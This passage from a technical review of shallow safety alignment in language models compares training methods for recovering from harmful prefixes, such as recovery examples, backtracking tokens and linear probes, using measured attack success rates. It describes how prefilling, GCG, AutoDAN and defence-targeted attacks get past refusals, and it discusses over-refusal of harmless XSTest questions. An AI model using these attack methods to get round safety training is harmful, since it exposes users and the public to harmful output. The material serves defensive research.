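Their theorem extends this from one training step to many. Each step changes the late predictions slightly, so the assumption still holds with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, and the same argument applies to the next step. If the learning rate is small enough, the late predictions end up within a chosen distance of the base model's.

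The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals, so the theorem can account for side effects. When a model is almost certain of the next harmful token, small changes to its weights hardly affect that prediction, even if they are large enough to change the opening. The model would therefore still complete a harmful answer much as the base model does.

The measurements support a much weaker assumption. Lyu and colleagues ran the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models over 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply over the first few positions, then levelled off around 0.5. They present this as support for a "soft" version of autoregressive consistency, and reasonably point out that several good wordings often share the probability. But at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ their bound is $2C$, and no token's gradient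 can exceed $1.41C$, so the theorem adds no constraint.

The bound applies to each token separately, and many small gradients can add up. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of at most about $0.014C$, but 100 such tokens could together contribute up to $1.4C$, about as much as one very surprising token. Their gradients may partly cancel, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

The limit on the learning rate also restricts how far the parameters can move in total. Suppose the late predictions are allowed to change by at most 0.01. If changing the parameters affects the early logits no more than the late ones, the first token's probabilities can change by at most about 0.07. Refusal training has to change them far more, so the theorem would apply only to training runs too short to teach refusal.

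The simpler observation behind the theorem still holds. Surprising tokens produce larger gradients, and refusals are most surprising at the start. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets about half the gradient of a very surprising one, so we should expect the signal to decline without a cutoff. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising conversations, the first few tokens had by far the largest gradients. The chat model was likely to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. This fine-tuning came after safety training, but the mechanism should be the same in both.

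The base-model experiment by Kwon independently supports the idea that models simply continue what they have begun.

### Distance from the start of the answer

Bach and colleagues claim more generally that autoregressive training itself weakens the signal at later positions. They define the gradient magnitude at position $t$ as the length of $\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and give two reasons why it should fall as $t$ grows. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention layers. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

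The first reason doesn't fit how transformers train. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training example in parallel and through the same number of layers, so the loss at token 500 has as direct a route to the weights as the loss at token 5. Long chains from one token to the next are a feature of older recurrent networks.

The second reason is true of the activations at early tokens, which affect later losses. But early and late positions share the same parameters, and the gradient magnitude as Bach and colleagues define it already includes every path from the loss at $t$ back through the earlier tokens. A later token has more of these paths, which could make its gradient larger.

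Their evidence doesn't settle the matter, because they plot how far the trained model differs from the base model, not the gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later, much as in other studies of shallow alignment. They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts, there were about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards.

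Bach and colleagues interpret the tokens as a sign of incomplete learning, but the count is higher early on, which would mean that learning is least complete at the start. They instead attribute the higher early count to competition between the two models' preferences, and this second explanation makes the measure hard to test. The comparison also paired a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the version change.

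In *ShallowDefend*, training had its largest effect around the decision token, which comes after a written assessment. If distance were the main cause, the effect should always be largest at the first token. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. This fits Young's account better, since the decision token carries much of the information about harm. But training also made the reply after the decision safer independently of the decision.

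### What shared weights carry to later tokens

Young's prediction about KL divergence treats each position as if it had its own parameters. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training it to say "I cannot" at the first token might also make "I cannot" more likely after a harmful prefix. Young accounts for this in an appendix and concludes that the model's predictions beyond the horizon will change, but in ways uncorrelated with harm, and that the chance of recovery after a harmful prefix will stay close to the base model's.

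The proof supports only part of this conclusion. The harm score is constant by definition beyond the horizon, so nothing can correlate with it there. A model that had learned to refuse after 100 harmful tokens would also satisfy the proposition, because its refusal would come too late to affect the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether recovery stays at the base level.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They gave each checkpoint the openings of harmful answers to AdvBench requests and let it continue them. They counted refusals and warnings with a keyword search and used a classifier to score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1.

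| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Refusals and warnings | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| First base model | 33% | 0.70 |
| End of pre-training | 50% | 0.67 |
| After SFT | 46% | 0.59 |
| After DPO | 79% | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 87% | 0.45 |

After SFT, the rate of refusals and warnings was about the same as at the end of pre-training, as Young would predict. DPO raised the rate to 79% and more than halved the harm score. After reinforcement learning, which did not train the model further on refusal, both warnings and harmful content became more common, so the keyword count overstates how well the final model recovers.

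Other models varied widely. The harm score fell from 0.59 to 0.17 between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.66 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

These results contradict the prediction that recovery always stays at the base level, but they don't establish that DPO on ordinary refusals caused the improvement. The checkpoints differ in training data as well as loss, and that data might have included answers that recover. The supplied openings may also have been short enough to fall inside the harm horizon.

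Orgad and colleagues also found signs that training had changed more than the opening words of a response. They disabled each checkpoint's ability to refuse, supplied a harmful opening, and removed a small set of weights that mattered for harmful answers but little for harmless ones. They could cut the harm score by 38.5% after SFT and by 94.1% after DPO while losing no more than ten percentage points on trivia questions. The weights used for harmful answers were therefore much easier to separate from the rest of the model by the DPO stage, though the researchers say a controlled experiment is needed to show whether DPO itself was responsible.

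Bach and colleagues also have evidence that the later changes matter for safety. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the logits of base-favored tokens in proportion to the gap between the base and instruct models, which exaggerated the changes from training. After a four-token harmful prefix, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the changes to later predictions should not have helped so much if those changes were unrelated to safety. However, the method also raised the KL divergence to between 6 and 10, and a disturbance that large might stop a harmful answer simply by interrupting it.

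How well refusal carries over to later tokens seems to depend heavily on context. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could still refuse after hundreds of tokens of a harmful answer, but mostly when an inserted marker made the text resemble the start of a new answer. Sharing weights across token positions can make a model more likely to recover after a short harmful opening without making it reliable after a long one.

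### Whether standard objectives can produce deep alignment

Young concludes in the abstract that "standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This is too strong as a general claim. It holds if the scorer gives no credit for anything after the opening, because a late refusal then adds nothing to the score. If the scorer does give credit for later tokens, the objective's best solution includes recovery, and the quality of the optimisation matters a great deal. In the discussion section, Young limits the claim to cases where harm has a short horizon.

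Lyu and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the SFT loss from the effect of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals to 256 harmful requests, mixed with harmless examples, and counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. Training on refusals at the start of the response still left the attack success rate at 75.3% after a 25-token harmful prefix and 84.3% after 100 tokens. When they put 50 harmful tokens before each refusal in the training data, the rates were 3.8% and 20.9%. Both runs used the same loss on the same refusals, so SFT can teach a model to recover from a harmful start if its training examples include one.

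Developers could make the same change in RLHF by starting some of the sampled answers with a harmful prefix. In the two-token example, if every answer began with "Sure", the second token's gradient would be 0.09, twice its original value and 100 times its value once "Sure" has become rare. Young might call this a new objective, since it changes the distribution over which the model's harm is averaged. The disagreement would then be partly about terminology, but the remedy doesn't require a new reward or an extra loss term.

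This approach requires a reward model that can detect when an answer recovers from a harmful start. Young acknowledges that a reward model learned from people's preferences may have a harm horizon of its own. If its training data contains few answers that start harmfully and then stop, it may score such an answer by its opening alone. The later tokens would then again get almost no gradient, however often the language model sampled them.

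## Training models to recover from a harmful opening

Refusal datasets seldom include examples of what a model should do after a harmful prefix, so the direct remedy is to add them. In 2024, four teams published ways of training a model to recover partway through a harmful answer. In the simplest, the model breaks off and refuses. Of the other three, one trains the switch to refusal at every position in the answer, one ranks early corrections above late ones, and one lets the model discard what it has written. All four use the SFT or DPO loss, and the new behaviour comes from the training text.

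### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues build a recovery example from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and attach the refusal directly to the cut. With the invented texts from earlier and a prefix of three words, the result is

> [harmful request] Sure, here is I cannot help with that.

Training computes the loss only on the refusal's tokens and uses the request and the harmful prefix as context, because a loss on "Sure, here is" would teach the model to open harmful answers that way. Most of the loss comes from the start of the refusal, where the model switches from complying to refusing. At the start of an answer, "I" had a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 3.00. After "Sure, here is", its probability might be 0.0001, which gives a loss of 9.21. The last words of the refusal are again easy to predict.

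The full objective adds a retain loss on harmless requests $x'$ and answers $y'$:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim\mathcal{D}_H,\;k\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\mathcal{D}_B}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The first part contains the term that a refusal-only loss lacks. Under the distribution $\mathcal{P}$, $k$ is 0 half the time, which produces an ordinary refusal example, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 tokens.

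The dataset $\mathcal{D}_H$ has only 256 triplets. Most of the requests came from red-teaming data, which people write to provoke harmful answers, and none overlapped with the test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy that had lost its safety training through fine-tuning wrote the harmful answers. Each training batch combined 16 safety examples with 64 harmless ones, for a safety weight of $\alpha = 0.2$. Over ten passes through the dataset, each triplet appeared about five times with a harmful prefix, whose length was redrawn each time. Training took about 160 steps. It started from the finished chat model because Meta had not released the data for its original safety training. Qi and colleagues consider this late start inferior to including recovery examples from the beginning.

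The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. GCG is an automated search for a string that makes a harmful opening likely when added to the prompt.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefix | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefix | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20-token prefix | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40-token prefix | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
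| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became slightly less useful, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model's predictions also differed much more from the base model's at late positions in harmful answers.

The prefilling results are the least surprising, since the test prefixes were within the range of lengths used in training. GCG and unusual sampling settings are better tests because the training data contained neither. GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, but this figure is the average of the three most successful of ten runs, so it describes a strong version of the attack.

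Lyu and colleagues compared training on the same refusals with and without harmful prefixes. Any additional refusal training might have helped somewhat, but their results indicate that most of the gain against prefilling comes from where the refusal starts. Zhao and colleagues later combined recovery examples with unlearning, which lowers the probability of the harmful text itself.

### A switch at every position

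A recovery example contains a single switch, at whichever position the random draw selects. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues propose decoupled refusal training, which adds a switch at every position of the harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t})\Big].$$

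The first term of the loss is a recovery example whose prefix can be any length up to the whole harmful answer. In the second term, the model reads the harmful answer, but the target at each position is the word "sorry" instead of the next harmful token. A 300-token answer gives 300 examples of switching to a refusal, all in one pass because the model processes the positions in parallel. The second term trains only the first word of the refusal. The model can learn the rest from the first term, and base models already complete refusals fairly well. As with recovery examples, the loss never rewards the model for predicting a harmful token.

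Yuan and colleagues paired 3,000 harmful requests with refusals from GPT-3.5-Turbo and harmful answers from a maliciously fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used about 60,000 ordinary instruction examples instead of a weighted retain loss. The main experiments started from base models, so earlier safety training could not influence the results. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-70B for ordinary refusal training, each term added separately, and both terms together.

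| Attack | Ordinary refusals | Harmful prefix only | Every position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack: request inside a coding task | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR: a second model keeps rewording the request | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| JailbreakChat: hand-written jailbreak prompts | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher: harmful examples in the prompt | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
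| CompletingAttack: request as plain text to complete | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN: automated variants of jailbreak prompts | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful prefixes alone helped a great deal against CompletingAttack, which resembles prefilling, but not against CodeAttack or PAIR. In CodeAttack, the harmful content appears only as the model completes a program, so the model has to react to its own output at an unpredictable point. DPO on the same safe and harmful answers did not help against CodeAttack either, so including harmful answers in the data is not enough. The dense signal from the second term seems to matter, but that term also adds far more refusal targets per example, and part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure to refuse in general.

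Average scores on mathematics, knowledge and open-ended instructions fell only slightly, from 81.9 to 81.4. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's safety training, the method also cut average attack success from 34.9% to 2.2%, while the average helpfulness score fell from 89.3 to about 87.

A late refusal might come after the model has given useful harmful steps. Yuan and colleagues checked for this with a stricter measure that counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any harmful step. The attack success rates hardly changed, so the refusals almost always came before the harmful details. The researchers also tried an attack aimed at the defence, which prefilled the model's answer with a refusal followed by a promise to answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request they tested.

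### Course-correction with preference pairs

*Course-Correction* (2024) uses DPO to train the model to prefer stopping a harmful answer to continuing it, and to prefer stopping early to stopping late. Xu, Cai and colleagues first measured how often existing models corrected themselves. For 500 harmful requests, they supplied the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer and sampled 20 short continuations at each length. GPT-4o judged which continuations contained a correction.

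Llama-3-8B-Instruct corrected itself in 96.3% of continuations on average, Llama-2-7B-Chat in 61.6%, and Qwen2-72B in 18.2%. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 reached 85.5%. Attacks can still succeed against a model with a high score, because a continuation can contain both a warning and harmful content.

The training data starts from 50,000 harmful requests with full harmful answers. Xu and colleagues cut each answer at punctuation marks roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a varying phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", and Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the rest of the correction. Together with a fully safe answer and the full harmful one, this gives six answers per request, ranked from best to worst:

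1. the fully safe answer;
2. the four corrected answers, earliest correction first;
3. the full harmful answer.

Six answers form 15 pairs, so the dataset has 750,000 preference pairs.

These pairs get around the weakness of DPO on ordinary refusals. Suppose the preferred answer turns back after $a$ harmful tokens and the rejected one continues past that point. Both begin with the same text $h_{\le a}$, so $\log\pi_\theta(h_{\le a}\mid x)$ appears on both sides of the DPO comparison and cancels. What remains is

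$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{correction}\mid x,h_{\le a}) \quad\text{against}\quad \log\pi_\theta(\text{more harmful text}\mid x,h_{\le a}).$$

In ten of the 15 pairs, both answers open harmfully, so the model can't widen the margin between them by making the harmful opening less likely. It has to change what it does after the opening. The other five pairs compare the fully safe answer with an answer that opens harmfully.

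Ranking earlier corrections higher may weaken late recovery. The answer that turns back after four fifths of the harmful text appears in five pairs and is preferred in only one, against the full harmful answer. In the other four, DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its correction, even though a model that has already written most of a harmful answer should still stop. The benchmark ends at 80 tokens, so it cannot show whether training weakened recovery after longer prefixes.

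Training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average correction rate from 61.6% to 83.5%, and Qwen2-7B's from 85.5% to 86.9%. The GCG attack's success rate on the Llama model fell from 71.0% to 38.6%, but PAIR's fell only from 10% to 8% and AutoDAN's from 54% to 52%. On Qwen2-7B, AutoDAN still succeeded 97% of the time. Scores on most general ability benchmarks changed little. HellaSwag scores stayed the same, but Qwen2-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.41 to 7.95.

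### Backtracking with a reset token

After a recovery or a course-correction, the harmful opening is still part of the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead give the model a special reset token. When the model produces it, the software shows the user only the new answer that follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid similar content.

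Training has two stages. In the SFT stage, the loss covers the reset token and the safe answer after a harmful prefix, plus the safe answer on its own:

$$-\log\pi_\theta\big([\text{RESET}],\,r\mid x,h_{\le k}\big) - \log\pi_\theta(r\mid x).$$

Here $r$ can be any safe answer, including a refusal. To choose the prefix, Zhang, Chi and colleagues try random cuts until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the text up to the cut as unsafe. The model thus learns to reset after unsafe text has appeared.

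The DPO stage uses two kinds of pair:

- After a harmful prefix, the model should prefer a reset and a safe answer to continuing the harmful one.
- After a safe prefix, it should prefer finishing the safe answer to a reset followed by a harmful one.

The second stage, DPO, was essential. On harmful test prompts, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of answers after SFT, compared with 49.9% after DPO. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of these prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B, backtracking reduced the rate from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

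The differences under attack were larger. The last row is for a version of GCG that was designed to defeat this method and also searches for text that suppresses the reset token at every position.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, baseline | Llama-3-8B, backtracking | Gemma-2-2B, baseline | Gemma-2-2B, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
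| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| GCG against resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

AutoDAN worked better than the attack built specifically against resets. AutoDAN's long prompts look quite different from the training data, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues suspect that the model's resetting does not transfer well to them. Attackers can also succeed more often by sampling repeatedly. When ten answers were sampled for each prompt, at least one was unsafe for 16% of prompts with backtracking and 66% without it.

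The defence assumes that attackers cannot control the reset token. A company that hosts the model can hide the deleted text and block attempts to change the token's probability, but someone running the weights on their own computer can read the text before the reset or stop the model from generating the token.

Deleting the whole answer is wasteful when only one sentence in several pages is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains models to go back to any point and replace only the part that breaks a rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) adds reinforcement learning and has the model state the type of violation and how many tokens to remove. It reports that training on data generated with the earlier paper's method made a model clearly worse on ordinary chat prompts.

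### Incoherent examples

Qi and colleagues accept that training examples like "Sure, here is I cannot help with that" are incoherent. They think the examples are needed for that reason, since such text would rarely appear in the training data otherwise. A prefilling attack creates an equally artificial situation.

Xu and colleagues cut the harmful opening at punctuation and add a linking phrase before the correction, which produces more natural text. Three annotators checked 200 of the corrections and, by majority vote, accepted 98% of them. The trained model's own corrections are not always as smooth. In one printed sample, the trained Qwen2-7B breaks off after a comma with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that".

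A more serious concern is that abrupt switches conflict with the rest of the model's training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues argue in *Any-Depth Alignment* that ordinary instruction training rewards smooth continuation, while recovery examples reward breaking off, so further instruction training can undo the recovery training. They fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions, and within 50 steps its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefix dropped from 90% to 10%. The drop fits their argument, but harmless fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary refusals, so the result does not show that the abruptness of the switches was the cause. One could test this by training two models on the same requests, one with abrupt switches and one with smooth ones, and then fine-tuning both on harmless instructions.

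### False switches

Many of the prefixes in harmful answers are harmless in themselves. "Sure, here is" could open a recipe, and a model that learns to refuse after those words might break off harmless answers. About a tenth of the prefixes in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples are ten tokens or shorter. Decoupled refusal training goes further by training the model to say "sorry" after each of the opening words of every harmful answer. The request is harmful in all these examples, so a model can in principle learn to distinguish them from harmless requests, and the retain loss trains it to continue after the same words when the request is harmless.

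The evidence on whether models learn this is mixed. With decoupled refusal training, Llama-3-70B refused 64.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training. XSTest counts refusals anywhere in an answer, so the increase might come mostly from refusals at the first token. Yuan and colleagues brought the rate down to 18.0% by adding 200 borderline examples, but average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They took those examples from XSTest and tested on its remaining questions, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless questions.

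Training on recovery examples alone seems to cause less over-refusal. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of XSTest questions, slightly less than the original model's 14.0%. However, they report that the same kind of training increased over-refusal in Llama-2.

Both stages of backtracking training include safeguards against unnecessary resets, yet the model still resets far more often than it needs to. It reset in about half of its answers to harmful prompts, although the baseline model gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. The preference pairs may be partly responsible. In the second kind of pair, the rejected answer resets and then turns harmful, so the model can satisfy the DPO objective by avoiding the harmful text while still resetting. No pair penalises a reset from one safe answer to another. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention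 adding such pairs but did not try it.

An unnecessary reset delays the user's answer but doesn't prevent it. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's logit removed most of this slowdown while keeping a similar level of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

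### Longer prefixes and Any-Depth Alignment

Qi and colleagues trained on prefixes of up to 100 tokens and tested on prefixes of up to 40. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from the openings of harmful answers by their fine-tuned GPT model. Recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B refused often after short prefixes, but their refusal rate fell steadily as prefixes grew longer, to an average of about 40% at 500 tokens. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe this as an arms race in which the attacker only has to supply a longer prefix than the developer trained on.

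The training partly carried over to longer prefixes. At 500 tokens, five times the longest training prefix, the recovery-trained Gemma model still refused about half the time, while the original almost never did. The test covered only Qi and colleagues' method. Decoupled refusal training places switches to refusal throughout the harmful answer, so its effect might last over longer prefixes, though this would also depend on the length of the answers in its data. Both methods train on answers that are harmful from the start, so neither specifically covers harmful text that appears partway through a safe response.

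Besides fading, the protection from recovery training also varied by attack. It cut GCG's success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 56% to 18%, but AutoDAN's stayed above 90%. Attacks like AutoDAN change how the model interprets the request, and training on short harmful prefixes does little to prepare it for that.

The alternative in *Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the weights alone. It builds on the observation that a model can still recognise and refuse a harmful answer late on if the text looks like the start of a new turn. While the model is writing, the software periodically makes a temporary copy of the conversation and inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. It can then do one of two things:

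- **Rethinking** lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the marker. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and carries on.
- **The linear probe** skips the extra text. A simple classifier reads the model's activations at the marker and stops the answer if they indicate harm.

These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefix. The last column gives refusals or false alarms on harmless XSTest questions.

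| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

The probe stayed close to 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens on every open-weight model tested. Rethinking depends more on the model's original safety training and did worse on a DeepSeek reasoning model, but it can work without access to activations. Long prefixes had reduced Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to 15% or less, and a simulated new turn restored it to at least 90%.

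The near-perfect scores probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat. Its harmful training examples and the prefixes in the test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, so it may have learned to detect that model's style as well as harmfulness. Results on other attacks, where the tested model writes the harmful text itself, are therefore more informative. On AdvBench requests, the probe reduced the average success of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a related method called TAP against Gemma-2-9B from 76.5% to 2.0%, compared with 62.5% for recovery training. The probe was less effective in some cases, with GCG still succeeding 16% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B.

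A separate guard model can do much the same job as the probe. IBM's Granite Guardian caught between 95.6% and 99.6% of the harmful 500-token prefixes in the Gemma test. The probe's main advantage is speed. Each check reuses computation the model has already done and takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, whereas an 8-billion-parameter guard model needs almost half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The probe can therefore check an answer repeatedly while the user is reading it, although a few harmful tokens may get through between checks.

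Both versions of Any-Depth Alignment work only if whoever runs the model keeps them switched on. That suits a company serving a model from its own computers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out and prefill as many tokens as they like. Any protection against that person has to be in the weights.

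## Adding a penalty for failing to recover at each token

Recovery examples change the training data to teach a model to turn back from a harmful answer. Developers can also add a term to the training objective that penalizes the model, at each token of a harmful answer, for assigning low probability to a change of course. Young proposes such a penalty and works out what an ideal model would learn from it, but reports no experiments. Bach and colleagues ran experiments with a different penalty, which applies to tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does.

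### Three terms

Young starts by choosing a set $\mathcal{R}$ of recovery tokens, whose appearance suggests that the model is turning back to safety. The paper's examples are "I", "Sorry" and "I cannot". The probability of recovery is the total probability of these tokens, $\pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}\mid x,h_{<t})$, after the first $t-1$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$. Training then minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\text{Harm}(y)] \;+\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\pi_\theta(\mathcal{R}\mid x,h_{<t})\big)\Big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

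The first and last terms are the standard RLHF objective, and the middle term is the recovery penalty. $Q$ is a distribution of harmful answers that the developer supplies. At each position in such an answer, the penalty is one minus the model's probability of recovery. For example, if the model assigns recovery tokens a probability of 1% after "Sure, here is", the penalty there is 0.99. The constant $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, multiplies that weight again with each token.

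Because the harmful prefixes come from $Q$, the penalty still applies after the model itself has stopped writing harmful openings. The penalty also does not depend on the harm score, so it can provide a learning signal beyond the harm horizon, where ordinary RLHF provides none.

### The exact solution beyond the harm horizon

Beyond the horizon, the next token can't change the harm score, so the first term drops out. Take one position after a fixed prefix. Let $p$ be the model's probability of recovery there, $p_0$ the base model's, and $\beta=\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ the discounted weight. The penalty depends only on the total $p$. The cheapest way to reach a given $p$, in KL terms, is to scale all recovery tokens by one factor and all other tokens by another. What remains to minimise is

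$$\beta(1-p) + p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta.$$

The penalty adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of recovery, or equivalently multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$.

If the base model recovers with probability 1%, its odds of recovery are 1 to 99. A penalty of 4.6 for failing to recover multiplies those odds by about 99.5, which raises the probability of recovery to roughly 50%. The change is worthwhile because it reduces the expected penalty by about 2.3 while adding about 1.6 nats of KL divergence at that position.

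Without a discount, the model has this 50% chance at every position beyond the horizon. With $\gamma=0.95$, it fades quickly. These figures use the same $p_0$ and $\mu$ and assume that the horizon lies before position 6:

| Position | Discounted weight | Probability of recovery | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.56 | 26% | 0.64 |
| 11 | 2.75 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 21 | 1.65 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 51 | 0.35 | 1.4% | 0.001 |

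So a discount of 0.95 still produces fairly shallow alignment, even though it looks mild. To reach 50% at token 100, $\mu$ would need to be about 740.

These are chances for a single token, and they accumulate. A model with a 50% chance of producing a recovery token at every step writes, on average, one more harmful token before it does so. Even with a constant 1% chance, it would produce a recovery token within the next 100 tokens 63% of the time.

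Within the horizon, recovery tokens still gain $\beta$, and the harm term subtracts from every token $\lambda$ times the expected harm of the answers it leads to. The two effects usually reinforce each other, but Young notes that they conflict when a recovery token would raise expected harm, for example by starting an incoherent refusal.

The simple formula therefore applies exactly at the positions where stopping would not reduce the harm score, since a position where stopping did reduce it would lie within the horizon. A developer who wants the model to recover at those positions must believe that the harm score leaves something out, such as the harm in the steps still to come. Young accepts that refusing halfway through can sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and adding context.

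### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the base model gives recovery tokens a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ after every prefix from $Q$, up to position $T$. Young proves that the best solution then recovers, at every position between the horizon and $T$, with probability at least

$$\epsilon^* = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_{\min}}{1-p_{\min}} + \mu\gamma^{T-1}\Big).$$

The worst case is the lowest base probability at the last position, where the discounted weight is smallest. With $p_{\min}=1\%$, $\mu=4.6$ and no discount, the bound is 50% at any depth. With the 0.95 discount, an attacker who supplies 20 harmful tokens reduces it to about 5%. If $\mu$ is doubled, the attacker needs only 13 or 14 more tokens to reduce the bound to the same level.

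The lower limit $p_{\min}$ is never zero, but it may be tiny. If it is one in a million, the discounted weight has to reach 13.8 for an even chance of recovery, just as $\lambda$ did in the standard objective. Yang and colleagues measured a refusal signal that weakened along a harmful prefix, which suggests that recovery tokens may become less probable too. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues could restore refusals hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. Both teams studied safety-trained models, so their findings are most relevant if developers add the penalty after safety training and use the safety-trained model as the KL reference.

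The guarantee covers only prefixes that $Q$ can produce. If $Q$ contains harmful answers of up to 100 tokens, the theorem does not cover a 500-token prefix. It also does not cover the attack in which Lyu and colleagues insert harmful text into a refusal, unless $Q$ includes such mixtures. Young analyses one request at a time, so the proof does not account for weights being shared across requests. Because of this sharing, a model that learns to say "Sorry" after harmful text may also say it more often in harmless answers.

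There is another gap in the theorem. The penalty averages over prefixes from $Q$, whereas the KL term averages over text that the model itself writes. Young shows in an appendix that the effective weight is therefore

$$\mu\gamma^{t-1}\cdot\frac{q(h_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(h_{<t}\mid x)},$$

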